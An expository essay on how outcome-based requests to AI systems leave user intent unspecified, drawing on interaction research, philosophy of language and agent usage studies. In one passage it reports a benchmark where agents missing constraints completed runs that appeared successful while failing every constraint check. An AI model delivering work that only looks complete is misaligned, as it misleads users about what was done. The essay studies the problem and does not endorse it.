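# Specifying user intent to AI systems: why outcome-based requests make it harder

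## What a request says and what the person wants

People mostly instruct AI systems in ordinary language, and many of their instructions name a result but not the steps. For example, someone who types "Plan a weekend away for my parents' anniversary" expects an itinerary, perhaps with the rooms already booked. The system has to choose a place, a date, a price range and many other details that the request leaves open. For each one, it can guess, look for evidence or ask the user.

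A person's *intent* is the outcome they want, whether or not they have stated it or fully worked it out. The *request* is what they give the system, usually words but sometimes files or gestures. An *outcome-based request* names a desired result and leaves the method to the system. The *specification gap* is the difference between the requirements stated in the request and those the result must meet to be what the person wants or needs. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as editing files or using websites, to complete a task.

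*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) takes this notion of intent from the philosophy of mind. A belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire or intention sets a condition that the world ought to change to meet. That condition is the intent, whether it comes from a firm decision or a passing wish. People don't have to spell it out when they carry out their own intentions, but when a system acts for them, the system has to get it from them somehow.

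### From steps to results

Jakob Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, divides the history of computer use by what the user has to specify. In *batch processing*, from about 1945, users wrote out a complete workflow, handed it in, often on punched cards, and collected the output later, often the next morning. A small error could result in meaningless output or none at all, and users commonly needed several days to get a batch right. *Command-based interaction* arrived with time-sharing around 1964 and includes both typed command lines and the windows and icons of a modern laptop. The user gives one command at a time and can check the result and change course before giving the next. Nielsen points out that these users don't need a full goal in mind when they start.

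ChatGPT and the image generators introduced what Nielsen calls *intent-based outcome specification*, in which the user describes the desired result and the machine works out how to produce it. Nielsen asked Bing Image Creator for a pulp science-fiction magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit and two red moons over an airless planet, and it returned four candidates in a few seconds. Making such an image in Photoshop in 2021 would have taken hundreds of commands.

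Nielsen was not happy with the space suits. The description had mentioned a space suit and left its look to the generator. An illustrator working by commands would have had to draw the suit, and in drawing it would have decided what it looked like. That is the main thing that changes when a user names a result. A hotel booking site works by commands, and typically it will not show a price until the user has entered dates and a number of guests, so the form forces those decisions. The sentence about the anniversary forces none of them. (Nielsen also doubted that the new style deserved the name "interaction", since it involved no turn-taking. That part has dated, because agents can now ask questions during a task and revise what they have delivered.)

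Outcome specification is supposed to remove a difficulty that Donald Norman, in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), called the *gulf of execution*, the distance between a person's goals and the physical controls of the machine. One of Norman's examples is a bath with two taps, one for hot water and one for cold. The bather cares about the total flow and the temperature, but each tap changes both. The flow is the sum of the hot and cold rates, and the temperature depends on their ratio. To make the water hotter without changing the flow, the bather has to turn both taps at once. A mixer tap has one movement for flow and another for temperature, so the bather can adjust each separately.

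In Norman's account, a user crosses the gulf in four steps: forming an intention, specifying a sequence of actions, executing the actions, and making contact with the machine's input devices. With an outcome-based request, the system does nearly all of the specifying and executing. A daughter who types the anniversary request writes just one sentence, but she still has to form the intention herself, and she can write that sentence before she has finished forming it.

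Norman described a second gulf, the *gulf of evaluation*, which runs the other way, from the machine's state back to the person's goals. Outcome-based requests probably widen it. The itinerary arrives with dozens of choices already made, and the daughter has to notice the ones that matter. Nielsen similarly argues that users who don't know how something was done can find it harder to correct.

### Said, meant and wanted

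People also convey more than they say when they talk to each other. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) distinguished what a speaker *says*, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates*, or conveys without saying it. For example, someone standing by a stopped car says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has said only where a garage is. But the answer would be irrelevant if the garage were shut or had no petrol, so the driver can infer that, as far as the passer-by knows, it is open and has some to sell. The inference rests on what Grice called the cooperative principle, the presumption that people fit their contributions to the accepted purpose of the conversation.

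The same reasoning applies to the daughter's sentence. She would have no reason to mention the anniversary if any weekend would do, so she implies that the trip should fall near it. She also implies that the trip should feel like a celebration. A system could meet neither requirement and still follow her literal words, for example by booking two nights at an airport hotel six months after the anniversary.

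According to Grice, a hearer works out an implicature from the words, the context and background knowledge, and from the fact that both parties have all this and know that they do. This last condition may not hold when the hearer is a machine. The daughter's brother knows that their mother hates flying, and the daughter knows that he knows, so she need not mention it. An AI system has no such knowledge unless somebody has supplied it.

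Grice's distinction also leaves out much of what the daughter wants. An implicature is something the speaker expects the hearer to be able to work out. She would be appalled by a bill for £3,000, but she wasn't implying a limit, because she didn't think about money while she was typing. She wants or needs many things that she neither said nor meant to convey, and outcome-based requests leave out a lot of them.

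### Two meanings of "intent alignment"

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. It depends on the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant may still misread an instruction or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect. In Christiano's view, better knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

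In human-computer interaction research, *Beyond Prompts* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as "ensuring that AI produces outcomes as intended by users" and argues that Nielsen's outcome specification has made this goal a more significant problem.

A system can have the right motive and still deliver the wrong result. In Christiano's example, A buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because A was trying to do what H wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. By Kim and colleagues' definition, it was a failure. In the anniversary case, an agent might find an old message in which the daughter wrote that her parents loved a week in the mountains, and book a mountain lodge in good faith, although her parents no longer like mountains. Conversely, a booking assistant tuned to favour hotels that pay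 commission might, by luck, pick exactly the hotel the parents would have chosen.

Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow, on the grounds that a broader one would include problems that are less urgent and probably call for different techniques. That seems fair for Christiano's question, which is whether powerful systems will work against the people who run them. The two meanings overlap in one respect, because Christiano expects an aligned system to try to clarify the operator's preferences, weighing how important the decision is, how confident the system is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Still, the system's motives are little help to a user whose parents are on the wrong mountain. Below, "intent alignment" has the meaning used in interaction research, which is the match between what a system produces and what its user intends.

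### Kinds of missing detail

To produce that match, a system has to deal with the details that the request leaves out. To compare 198 published systems, Ram and colleagues sorted these details by what the user has in mind for them.

A detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. For example, two trains leave ten minutes apart, and the daughter does not mind which one her parents take. A detail is *underexpressed* if the user has a definite answer that has not reached the system, such as the daughter's £600 limit. A detail is *indeterminate* if the user has no answer yet but is not indifferent. The daughter has not thought about whether to choose the coast or a city, but if she is shown a harbour town and a museum weekend, she will turn one down and form a preference in doing so.

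Ram and colleagues trace both the underconstrained and the indeterminate detail to the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people's plans are normally partial. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) explain that people have limited capacity to deliberate and cannot foresee how the world will change, so a highly detailed plan for the far future is mostly wasted effort. People instead fix an end and leave the means for later. Someone might decide to pick up a book at the bookshop but put off deciding what route to take and whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. Leaving the payment open also keeps plans compatible. A person who intends to spend all their cash at lunch cannot consistently plan to pay cash for the book, but can still plan to buy it. People only have to fill in the plan by the time the next step depends on it.

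In Bratman's account, the person who leaves a detail open also returns to it later. But when the daughter delegates the weekend to an AI system, the system reaches the detail before she does. It cannot tell from her request alone whether she left the detail open because she doesn't care about it or because she planned to decide later. Ram and colleagues distinguish underconstrained from indeterminate details by whether the user needs to settle them at all.

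They don't apply their definition of an underconstrained intent consistently. By that definition, any reasonable choice satisfies the intent, yet they also describe the gap as something users leave open "whether deliberately or without considering it". A person who has never considered a detail may turn out to care about it a great deal, in which case the intent was indeterminate all along. Part of the trouble is that they were working from published descriptions of systems, which don't show what users think, so they coded what each design assumes about its users.

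Details can also be underexpressed for other reasons, often because the user has not mentioned them, like the £600, and sometimes because the user knows them but cannot put them into words. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd of thousands, but few can explain how. Ram and colleagues cite Polanyi to explain why people so often convey what they want through examples and partial sketches instead of statements. In one of their cases of an underexpressed detail, a parent setting up an automatic alert may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to list the criteria. Similarly, the daughter would recognise her parents' sort of hotel at once but cannot list what defines it.

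This makes tacit knowledge easy to confuse with an indeterminate preference, because in both cases the user will say something like "I'll know it when I see it". What differs is whether the answer existed beforehand. A rough test is to imagine that the system had shown other pictures. If the daughter has tacit knowledge, she should end up at the same sort of hotel whichever pictures came first. If her preference is indeterminate, other pictures could have given her another preference. (Ram and colleagues say as much about systems that let users choose among generated candidates: a different set would have produced a different intent.)

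Research on agents that question their users has tended to overlook cases where the user has not yet formed a preference. *Beyond expert users* (2026), which argues that agents should help people construct their preferences, notes that earlier work assumes users can supply any preference when asked. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests of how well agents collaborate with users, gives a counterexample. A shopper looking for running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates, but may want them as soon as the agent mentions shoes that have them. The shopper could not have named this feature if the agent had only asked for a list of the features they wanted.

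A plan can also fail because of an *unknown requirement*, which is something the task demands that the user does not know about or is mistaken about. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for agents built around such requirements. In its running example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The instruction is sensible, but the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a plain retry charges the customer twice. Reading the logs would reveal this, but questioning the user about preferences probably wouldn't, because the user would have to know about the lost responses to mention them.

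Liu and colleagues state the idea formally. A task has a set of true requirements R = {r₁, …, rₙ}, and a finished piece of work x either meets each one (value 1) or does not (value 0). The outcome is the product

U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x),

which equals 1 only if the work meets every requirement. The user begins with R̃₀, a partial and possibly mistaken understanding of R, and the first instruction states R̃₀. Liu and colleagues use "specification gap" for the difference between R̃₀ and R. That is narrower than the sense given at the start, since it leaves out anything the user knows and has not mentioned.

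An all-or-nothing product suits payments better than holidays, because a double charge is wrong, while a hotel ten minutes further from the station is only slightly worse. *AcCoRD* allows for this by letting its users hold some preferences flexibly. For software, at least, first instructions usually seem to be incomplete. In 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary, and that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself. These counts include whatever came up afterwards, so they do not measure users' ignorance alone.

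The anniversary request is especially prone to unknown requirements because the daughter is asking for a trip that her parents will take. She can be wrong about what they would enjoy, as she can about any other fact, and asking her more questions will not correct the mistake.

### Ambiguity and missing information

A request can also be ambiguous, which is a different problem from leaving something out. "A weekend away for my parents' anniversary" could mean a trip for the two parents alone or one for the whole family. Neither reading includes a budget, so that information is missing rather than ambiguous. For Grice, identifying what a speaker says includes choosing between such readings. A listener who hears that somebody is "in the grip of a vice" has not fully identified the statement until they know whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool.

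*QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can ask for the missing piece of a reasoning problem, makes the distinction between ambiguity and underspecification precise by dividing the handling of a request into two stages. The reader first turns the sentence into a problem, made up of variables, constraints that relate them and a target variable to find, and then solves it. Ambiguity arises in the first stage, when one sentence could describe several problems. Underspecification arises in the second, when the problem is clear but lacks a value or a constraint. For example, "Janet had some eggs and ate one" is clear, and the number of eggs left is the number she had minus one, but the number she had is unknown, so nobody can work out the answer.

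Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extend this to problems that lack several values at once. They count an answer as known when it is the same in every situation compatible with the available information, and they define the degree of underspecification, k, as the smallest number of further facts that guarantees this. They also explain that missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity, which tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request. Nothing in the request marks a missing value, so a model can assume one without saying so and answer confidently.

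Huang and colleagues' definition needs some adjusting to fit the anniversary request. It covers missing facts about the case, such as those about Janet's eggs or a ferry timetable, but expressly excludes the user's intent, which here includes the daughter's taste in hotels. The anniversary request also has no single right answer, since many weekends would please her. A better test for a request like hers is whether every plan still compatible with the information would be acceptable. Once only underconstrained details remain, the system has enough information to act.

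*LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks in a controlled way, uses "underspecification" only for requests that nobody can solve without the missing information, and notes that users may not know which details are necessary. The daughter's request is never unsolvable in this sense, and its gaps are dangerous because a system can always return some weekend. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on deliberately incomplete tasks. When the goal was vague or missing, the task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points compared with full instructions, in part because agents paused to request information in some runs. When the constraints were vague or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, but every completed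 run failed the checks for those constraints while appearing successful from the outside.

### The anniversary weekend, decision by decision

The table below lists decisions that the daughter's request leaves open. In this example, she has a spending limit of £600, wants to surprise her parents, and thinks their anniversary is a week later than it is. Her father has a bad knee he has not told her about. A *default* is the choice a system makes when nobody has told it what to choose.

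| Open decision | Kind of detail | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the parents go alone, or does the family come too? | Underexpressed; the wording is also ambiguous | A question to the daughter |
| How much may it cost? | Underexpressed | A question to the daughter; her past bookings give a rough idea |
| Is it a surprise? | Underexpressed | A question, before any confirmation goes to her parents |
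| What is "their sort of hotel"? | Underexpressed, and mostly tacit | The name or photographs of a place they loved |
| Coast or city? | Indeterminate | Two or three contrasting sketches of the weekend |
| Busy days or empty ones? | Indeterminate | Two sample itineraries to compare |
| The 9:10 train or the 9:20? | Underconstrained | A default |
| Which of two similar cafés for Saturday lunch? | Underconstrained | A default that is easy to change |
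| On what date does the anniversary fall? | Unknown requirement (she is mistaken) | A family calendar, or her brother |
| Can her father manage stairs? | Unknown requirement | Her mother; failing that, a step-free room as a precaution |
| Does the ferry run that weekend? | Unknown requirement | The operator's timetable |

Whether a decision is indeterminate, underexpressed or underconstrained depends on the person as much as on the decision itself. "Coast or city?" is indeterminate for this daughter. For a son whose parents have gone to the same fishing village for thirty years, it is underexpressed, and for someone whose parents are happy anywhere with a decent restaurant, it is underconstrained. If the mother typed the request herself, her husband's knee would probably be underexpressed, because she knew about it but hadn't thought to mention it. The same words can therefore need different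 handling for different users. The purpose of the trip can help settle a decision (if it is for two tired people to rest, empty days are better), but the system has to know or guess that purpose too.

Mistaking one kind for another causes its own problems. If the system treats the budget as underconstrained and falls back on a default, it may propose a weekend that she cannot afford. If it treats "coast or city?" as underexpressed and asks her, she may well make up an answer on the spot and drop it as soon as she sees the harbour. Asking her whether her father has trouble with stairs could be worse than not asking, because she would say no and believe it, and a system that accepted her answer would have no reason to look further.

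## Why asking for outcomes leaves more to the machine

The daughter's request left at least eleven decisions open, and a system that usually guesses correctly can still get the weekend wrong. If the system guesses each of n open decisions correctly with probability p, and the guesses are independent, the probability that all of them are right is pⁿ. At p = 0.95, that is about 0.77 for five decisions and about 0.36 for twenty.

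| Chance of guessing each decision correctly | All right, 5 decisions | All right, 20 decisions | All right, 50 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The average number of wrong decisions is n(1 − p), and while errors are rare, pⁿ is close to e^(−n(1−p)). A system with a fifth of the error rate can therefore make five times as many decisions at about the same risk. For example, 0.99²⁵ is about 0.78, almost the same as 0.95⁵. By this calculation, delegation gets riskier only if the number of delegated decisions grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

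### Where the calculation misleads

Real guesses are not independent. If the system mistakes the anniversary trip for a family holiday, it will probably book the wrong rooms, the wrong table and the wrong train seats. In the extreme case, every decision depends on a single reading of the trip's purpose, and twenty decisions at 95% are all right with probability 0.95, instead of 0.36 if they were independent. The average is still one wrong decision per weekend, but now all twenty decisions are right on nineteen weekends in twenty and all are wrong on the other. Getting one decision right can also make another less likely to be right. A system that spends generously on the right hotel may have too little left for the right restaurant, so the chance of getting both can be lower than p².

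The chance of a correct guess also varies between decisions. If a system has a 0.99 chance of guessing each of nineteen decisions correctly and a 0.5 chance on the twentieth, its chance of getting all twenty right is 0.41. Using the average of about 0.97 for every decision would give 0.50. One decision that the system has no good way to guess can therefore lower the chance of getting everything right more than a dozen easy ones do.

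Many decisions don't matter. The daughter would accept either train and either café, so only nine of the eleven decisions in the table can go wrong, which raises the chance of a flawless weekend at p = 0.95 from 0.57 to 0.63. Few people need a weekend to be flawless. Decisions also have no natural unit (choosing a train might be one decision, or three if the day, the time and the class are separate), so the formula is more useful for comparing cases than for predicting how often a particular system will fail.

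The formula also leaves out the user, who can catch mistakes. Suppose the daughter notices and fixes four in five of the wrong guesses before they do any harm. That cuts the effective error rate from 5% to 1% and raises the chance of getting all twenty decisions right from 0.36 to 0.82. Losing those checks would have the same effect as switching to a model with five times the error rate.

### Are people handing over more decisions?

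The longest run of data on this comes from the Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For each report, a Claude model sorts samples of users' conversations by type. A conversation is *directive* if the user gives Claude a task and it completes the task with minimal back-and-forth. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that the directive share on Claude.ai, the chat site, rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Anthropic had switched to a newer sorting model between those dates. When Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations again with the previous model, the increase was smaller but still significant. The increase also appeared across a wide range of occupations, so a change in the mix of tasks does not explain it.

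The rise then partly reversed. In a sample from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 32% of conversations were directive. Collaborative conversations, in which people learn something, refine a draft or have their own work checked, made up 52%, a majority again. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated how fast delegation was growing. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the collaborative share had risen slightly again, although its classifier also rated users as granting Claude slightly more autonomy. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less directive than newer users, which fits poorly with the idea that people simply delegate more as they gain experience.

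These chat figures have two weaknesses as evidence about n. First, coding work was moving from the chat site to agents over the same period, so the figures miss some of the heaviest delegation. Second, a directive conversation may leave very little for the AI to decide. "Translate this letter" delegates the whole task, but the letter determines most of the answer.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Calculations and translations scored lowest, and apps, websites, games and presentations were among the highest. Anthropic also compared its chat and office products with Claude Code, its coding agent, on the same kinds of output. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds, and its average rating across all conversations was 0.37 points higher there. About two thirds of that gap came from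 people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. A typical blog post took 13 rounds in the chat and office products, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

The model may explain part of this difference, since 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, Anthropic's more capable model class, compared with 10% of the others. But among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so the choice of product probably matters more. This evidence only compares products at one time, and people who write blog posts with a coding agent may be unusual. Some may also keep notes or earlier posts in the project folder, which would provide details that the prompt leaves out.

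Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people hand over to Claude, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Each prompt led to about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred.

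Users are probably indifferent to many execution decisions, but not all. In Liu and colleagues' payment example, how to retry a timed-out payment looks like an execution decision, but the obvious choice charges the customer twice. The classifier's list is also probably incomplete, because an option that neither the user nor Claude considered doesn't appear in the transcript.

Handing over more work does not by itself lead to more failures. A prompt from a user whom the classifier rated as an expert at the task set off about twelve actions, against five for a novice. Yet sessions rated intermediate or above ended in verified success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. A likely reason is that people who know the subject settle the decisions that matter and leave the others open. (The classifier rated expertise from the same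 transcripts, partly by who corrected whom, so a session that went well may also have made its user look more expert.)

### Fewer chances to notice a mistake

When a writer and Claude work on a blog post over thirteen rounds, the writer sees a dozen drafts before the last one and can notice in any of them that Claude has misunderstood the point of the piece. If the writer asks for the whole post in a single prompt, the finished post is the only draft they can check.

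An intermediate step can be very effective at exposing a misunderstanding. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents. Some of these agents can write a plan before they change any code. The action that ends the planning stage made up only 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, where a turn is the work that follows one prompt. People often saw the plan and stopped the agent there, when changing direction took almost no effort.

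People can also check an agent's work by approving each action before the agent takes it, which Claude Code requires by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this figure passed 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that people interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step. That fits the most common reason for interrupting, which was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). But people can only interrupt work they are watching. Among customers who build their own software on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones,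 probably partly because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

The claim that agents run unattended for longer is only partly true. Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the median was about 20 seconds and the longest one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes, but durations fluctuated without steady growth. Long unattended runs therefore occur in the most ambitious tasks, and the typical turn has hardly changed. Duration is also only a rough measure of how much users delegate, because a faster model makes more decisions per minute.

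The number of agents may matter more than how long each one runs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents in interactive use there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic is an extreme case, but any user with several agents has the same problem on a smaller scale. The more the agents produce, the smaller the share that anyone checks, so the four-in-five catch rate in the earlier calculation looks optimistic.

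### Requests that nobody planned for

Unlike the designer of a hotel booking form, the designer of an open text box cannot list every decision in advance. The eleven decisions in the anniversary table would allow 2¹¹, or 2,048, different weekends even if each had only two options, and the next user may ask for something unrelated, such as a wedding speech.

Baumann and colleagues found some of this variety when they grouped developers' prompts by topic. Twenty topics covered 47.6% of the prompts, though they only counted topics with more than 500 prompts, and a looser rule would have placed more. Most of the variety is in the details, which a list of tasks can miss. Anthropic matches conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks, and nearly every task in its February 2026 sample had already appeared in an earlier one. But such a list can cover all trip planning in a few entries,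 and the daughter's brother would still plan a different weekend.

This affects p more than n. The maker of a booking form can test every field before launch, but the maker of a general-purpose agent can only test a sample of requests and hope the system guesses about as well on the ones nobody thought of.

### When the agent writes nearly all the code

SWE-chat is the best public evidence on what happens when delegation grows. Its sessions come from more than 700 public software projects whose developers chose to install a logging tool. The tool links each session to the code the developer saved to the project and records which lines the agent wrote. The agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code in under 20% of sessions in February 2026, and in over 50% by about September.

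Users pushed back in about 46% of prompts in the transcripts. A small language model labelled a prompt as pushback if the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Including interruptions, users pushed back or stepped in on 50.2% of turns, while Claude Code stopped to ask them something on only about 3%.

The pushback found in half of all turns includes more than misunderstood intent. Some of it is about ordinary bugs, where the agent interpreted the request correctly but failed to build what the user wanted, and some comes from users who changed their minds. The labelling is also rough. When the small model only had to sort prompts into pushback and everything else, its labels matched the researchers' on 79 of 100 prompts.

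Most of these sessions ended reasonably well. Another model scored each session out of 100, and 87.5% received at least 50, so much of the pushback seems to have been the normal work of getting from a first version to an acceptable one. These scores are probably too high, because the tool did not save sessions in which the developer gave up and threw everything away. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned this way and scored zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. The developers were also early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project.

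Pushback can also undercount problems, because people only object to what they notice. Users pushed back at about the same rate whether the agent wrote nearly all the code or none of it. But when Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner over the saved changes, it found 0.47 new weaknesses per thousand lines in sessions with almost total delegation, against 0.12 where people had written all the code themselves. Users rarely ask for code without security holes, though almost all of them want it. Users in the high-delegation sessions also kept a larger share of what the agent wrote (65%, against 56% where both had contributed code). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the code was closer to what users wanted or that users looked at it less carefully.

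### Do better models shrink the problem?

There is a good case that stronger models can make up for the extra decisions left to them. A stronger model knows more about what people usually want, reads the surrounding files more carefully and makes fewer plain mistakes, all of which raises p, the chance that it gets a given decision right. The expected number of errors is n(1 − p), so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten would let people delegate ten times as many decisions with no more errors than before. On this view, the growth in delegation is a sign of success. Appel and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the rise in directive conversations, which is that users may need fewer follow-ups when the first attempt is closer to what they had in mind.

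Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, tested whether stronger models need less correcting. They rebuilt 109 programming tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, including some from SWE-chat. In each task, a language model plays the original user. It knows what that user wanted and what prompted each of their comments, and after every turn it either stays silent or sends a message. An agent that already does what the user would have asked for should therefore hear fewer complaints. The score, called User Correction, is

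User Correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges,

where a nudge is a message that casts doubt on the work without calling it wrong. The simulated users were fairly convincing. When human judges saw a real and a simulated session side by side, they took the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Across seven models, those that completed more tasks tended to need fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. MiniMax-2.7 completed 40% of tasks and needed 2.17 corrections per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 63% and needed 1.38. The two weakest models account for much of this pattern. The other five needed between 1.38 and 1.59 corrections per task, and GLM-5.1 needed slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 despite completing fewer tasks.

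The test also included an older and a newer model from each of two families, which comes closer to showing progress over time. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the completion rate rose from 58% to 63% and corrections fell 13%, from 1.59 to 1.38. From GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, completion rose from 52% to 55%, but corrections only fell from 1.54 to 1.53. Each model attempted each task only twice, so that difference in corrections is too small to be meaningful. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, though neither newer model did worse on either measure.

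Evidence from real work is more impressive. At Anthropic, the success rate of Claude Code on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times they had to intervene per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Unless sessions also became much smaller, Claude Code made fewer errors per session, not just per decision. Over the seven months to April 2026, the share of all Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and Anthropic's estimate of what the average task would cost on a freelance market rose by 27%. However, Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled users, and the share of sessions spent fixing code could have fallen simply because people started using the tool for other things. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled in the same period.

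The SWE-chat figures are less encouraging, because the rates of pushback and interruption stayed roughly level from January to September 2026 although the models improved. One explanation is that people hand over more work as the agent gets more reliable, until errors are about as frequent as before. New and less experienced users could also have kept the average level. But a level rate per prompt is compatible with progress, because if each prompt now covers more work, the same amount of pushback means fewer errors per decision. The share of agent-written code that survived into the saved version offers some support for this, rising from 44.3% in the first release of the data in April to 59.4% in the September release. This evidence is weak because the number of projects more than tripled between the two releases and the mix of agents changed.

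SWE-Together can't settle the matter because it holds n constant by giving every model the same 109 tasks, whereas a real user with a better model may well ask for more. Wu and colleagues also chose sessions with clear goals and measurable outcomes. They acknowledge that this leaves little room for open-ended work, so indeterminate decisions like "coast or city?" rarely come up.

A better model may not help much with some of those decisions, because p has a ceiling. Suppose half the people who type the anniversary request want a trip for the couple and half want one for the whole family. No system can do better than 0.5 on that decision from the sentence alone. If eighteen of twenty decisions become certain and the other two stay at 0.7 for lack of evidence, the chance of getting everything right is 0.49. To do better, the system needs more information from the daughter or her files. Stronger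 models will probably be better at detecting that information is missing and at finding it, but they can't deduce a £600 limit she has never written down.

So better models seem to make fewer mistakes on a given request, at least in programming. We don't yet know whether people who use them end up with fewer unwanted choices in the finished work.

### What data would settle it

The error rate, rather than p, has to be compared with n, because p cannot rise above 1 while n can grow without limit. If people hand over twice as many decisions that matter, the error rate on those decisions has to fall by more than half for the results to improve.

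A convincing study would randomly assign similar people an older or a newer model and let them use it for their own work for several months. After each task, they would mark which of the choices the system had made for them mattered, and which of those were wrong. The number that mattered is n, and the proportion of those that were wrong is 1 − p. They would need to check again some weeks later, because a fault like the double charge may not show up until a customer complains. The researchers would also have to run the same set of requests on both models, to separate better guessing from a change in what people ask for.

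Parts of this already exist. Anthropic's classifier lists the decisions in a session, but Anthropic has reported only how people and Claude divide them, not how many there are. SWE-Together has the fixed set of requests. SWE-chat follows real projects over time, but the developers were not asked which of their objections were about intent.

If the newer model leaves fewer wrong choices in each finished piece of work, better models are shrinking the problem. If the number stays the same while people attempt more, they are getting more done with the same number of mistakes, which many would happily accept. It would be worrying if the number of objections at the time stayed the same while the number of faults discovered weeks later grew.

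## Why people leave things out of their requests

Mentioning the £600 limit would have taken the daughter a few seconds. People sometimes leave such things out because they didn't think of them or couldn't put them into words. But leaving things out is also a normal and often sensible part of talking. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language.

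### The gulf of envisioning

Norman's gulf of execution is the gap between a person's intention and a machine's controls. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pondoc and colleagues (2023) argue that interface researchers have mostly taken the intention for granted. This was possible because ordinary software helps people form intentions as they work. For example, a writer about to type a very long heading can picture it filling half the page, and shortens it. A prompt box doesn't help in this way, so the user has to imagine the result, and some of the steps towards it, before there is anything to look at. Subramonyam and colleagues call this *envisioning*, and the *gulf of envisioning* is the distance between having a goal and being able to write a prompt that would achieve it.

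One difficulty is knowing what the task should be. Suppose someone asks a model for a one-page summary of a two-page text. Someone writing the summary themselves would decide along the way what to put first, which nuances to keep and what to drop. Someone who delegates it has to make those choices in advance or leave them to the model.

Users may also not know how to instruct the system. Someone who wants a toast for Taylor's retirement can ask for it to be "funny", "heartfelt" or "punchy", but small changes in wording can change the toast greatly in ways the user can't easily predict. Some tasks are hard to describe because people know them too well. Most people would struggle to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one, because they recall the steps by doing them.

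People also have trouble knowing what to expect from the model. Someone who writes their own retirement toast for Taylor considers several stories and rejects most of them, so they can judge the final version against the alternatives. If they type "Write a retirement toast" instead, they get a finished text with nothing to compare it with, and they may find it hard to say whether the model could do better, let alone how.

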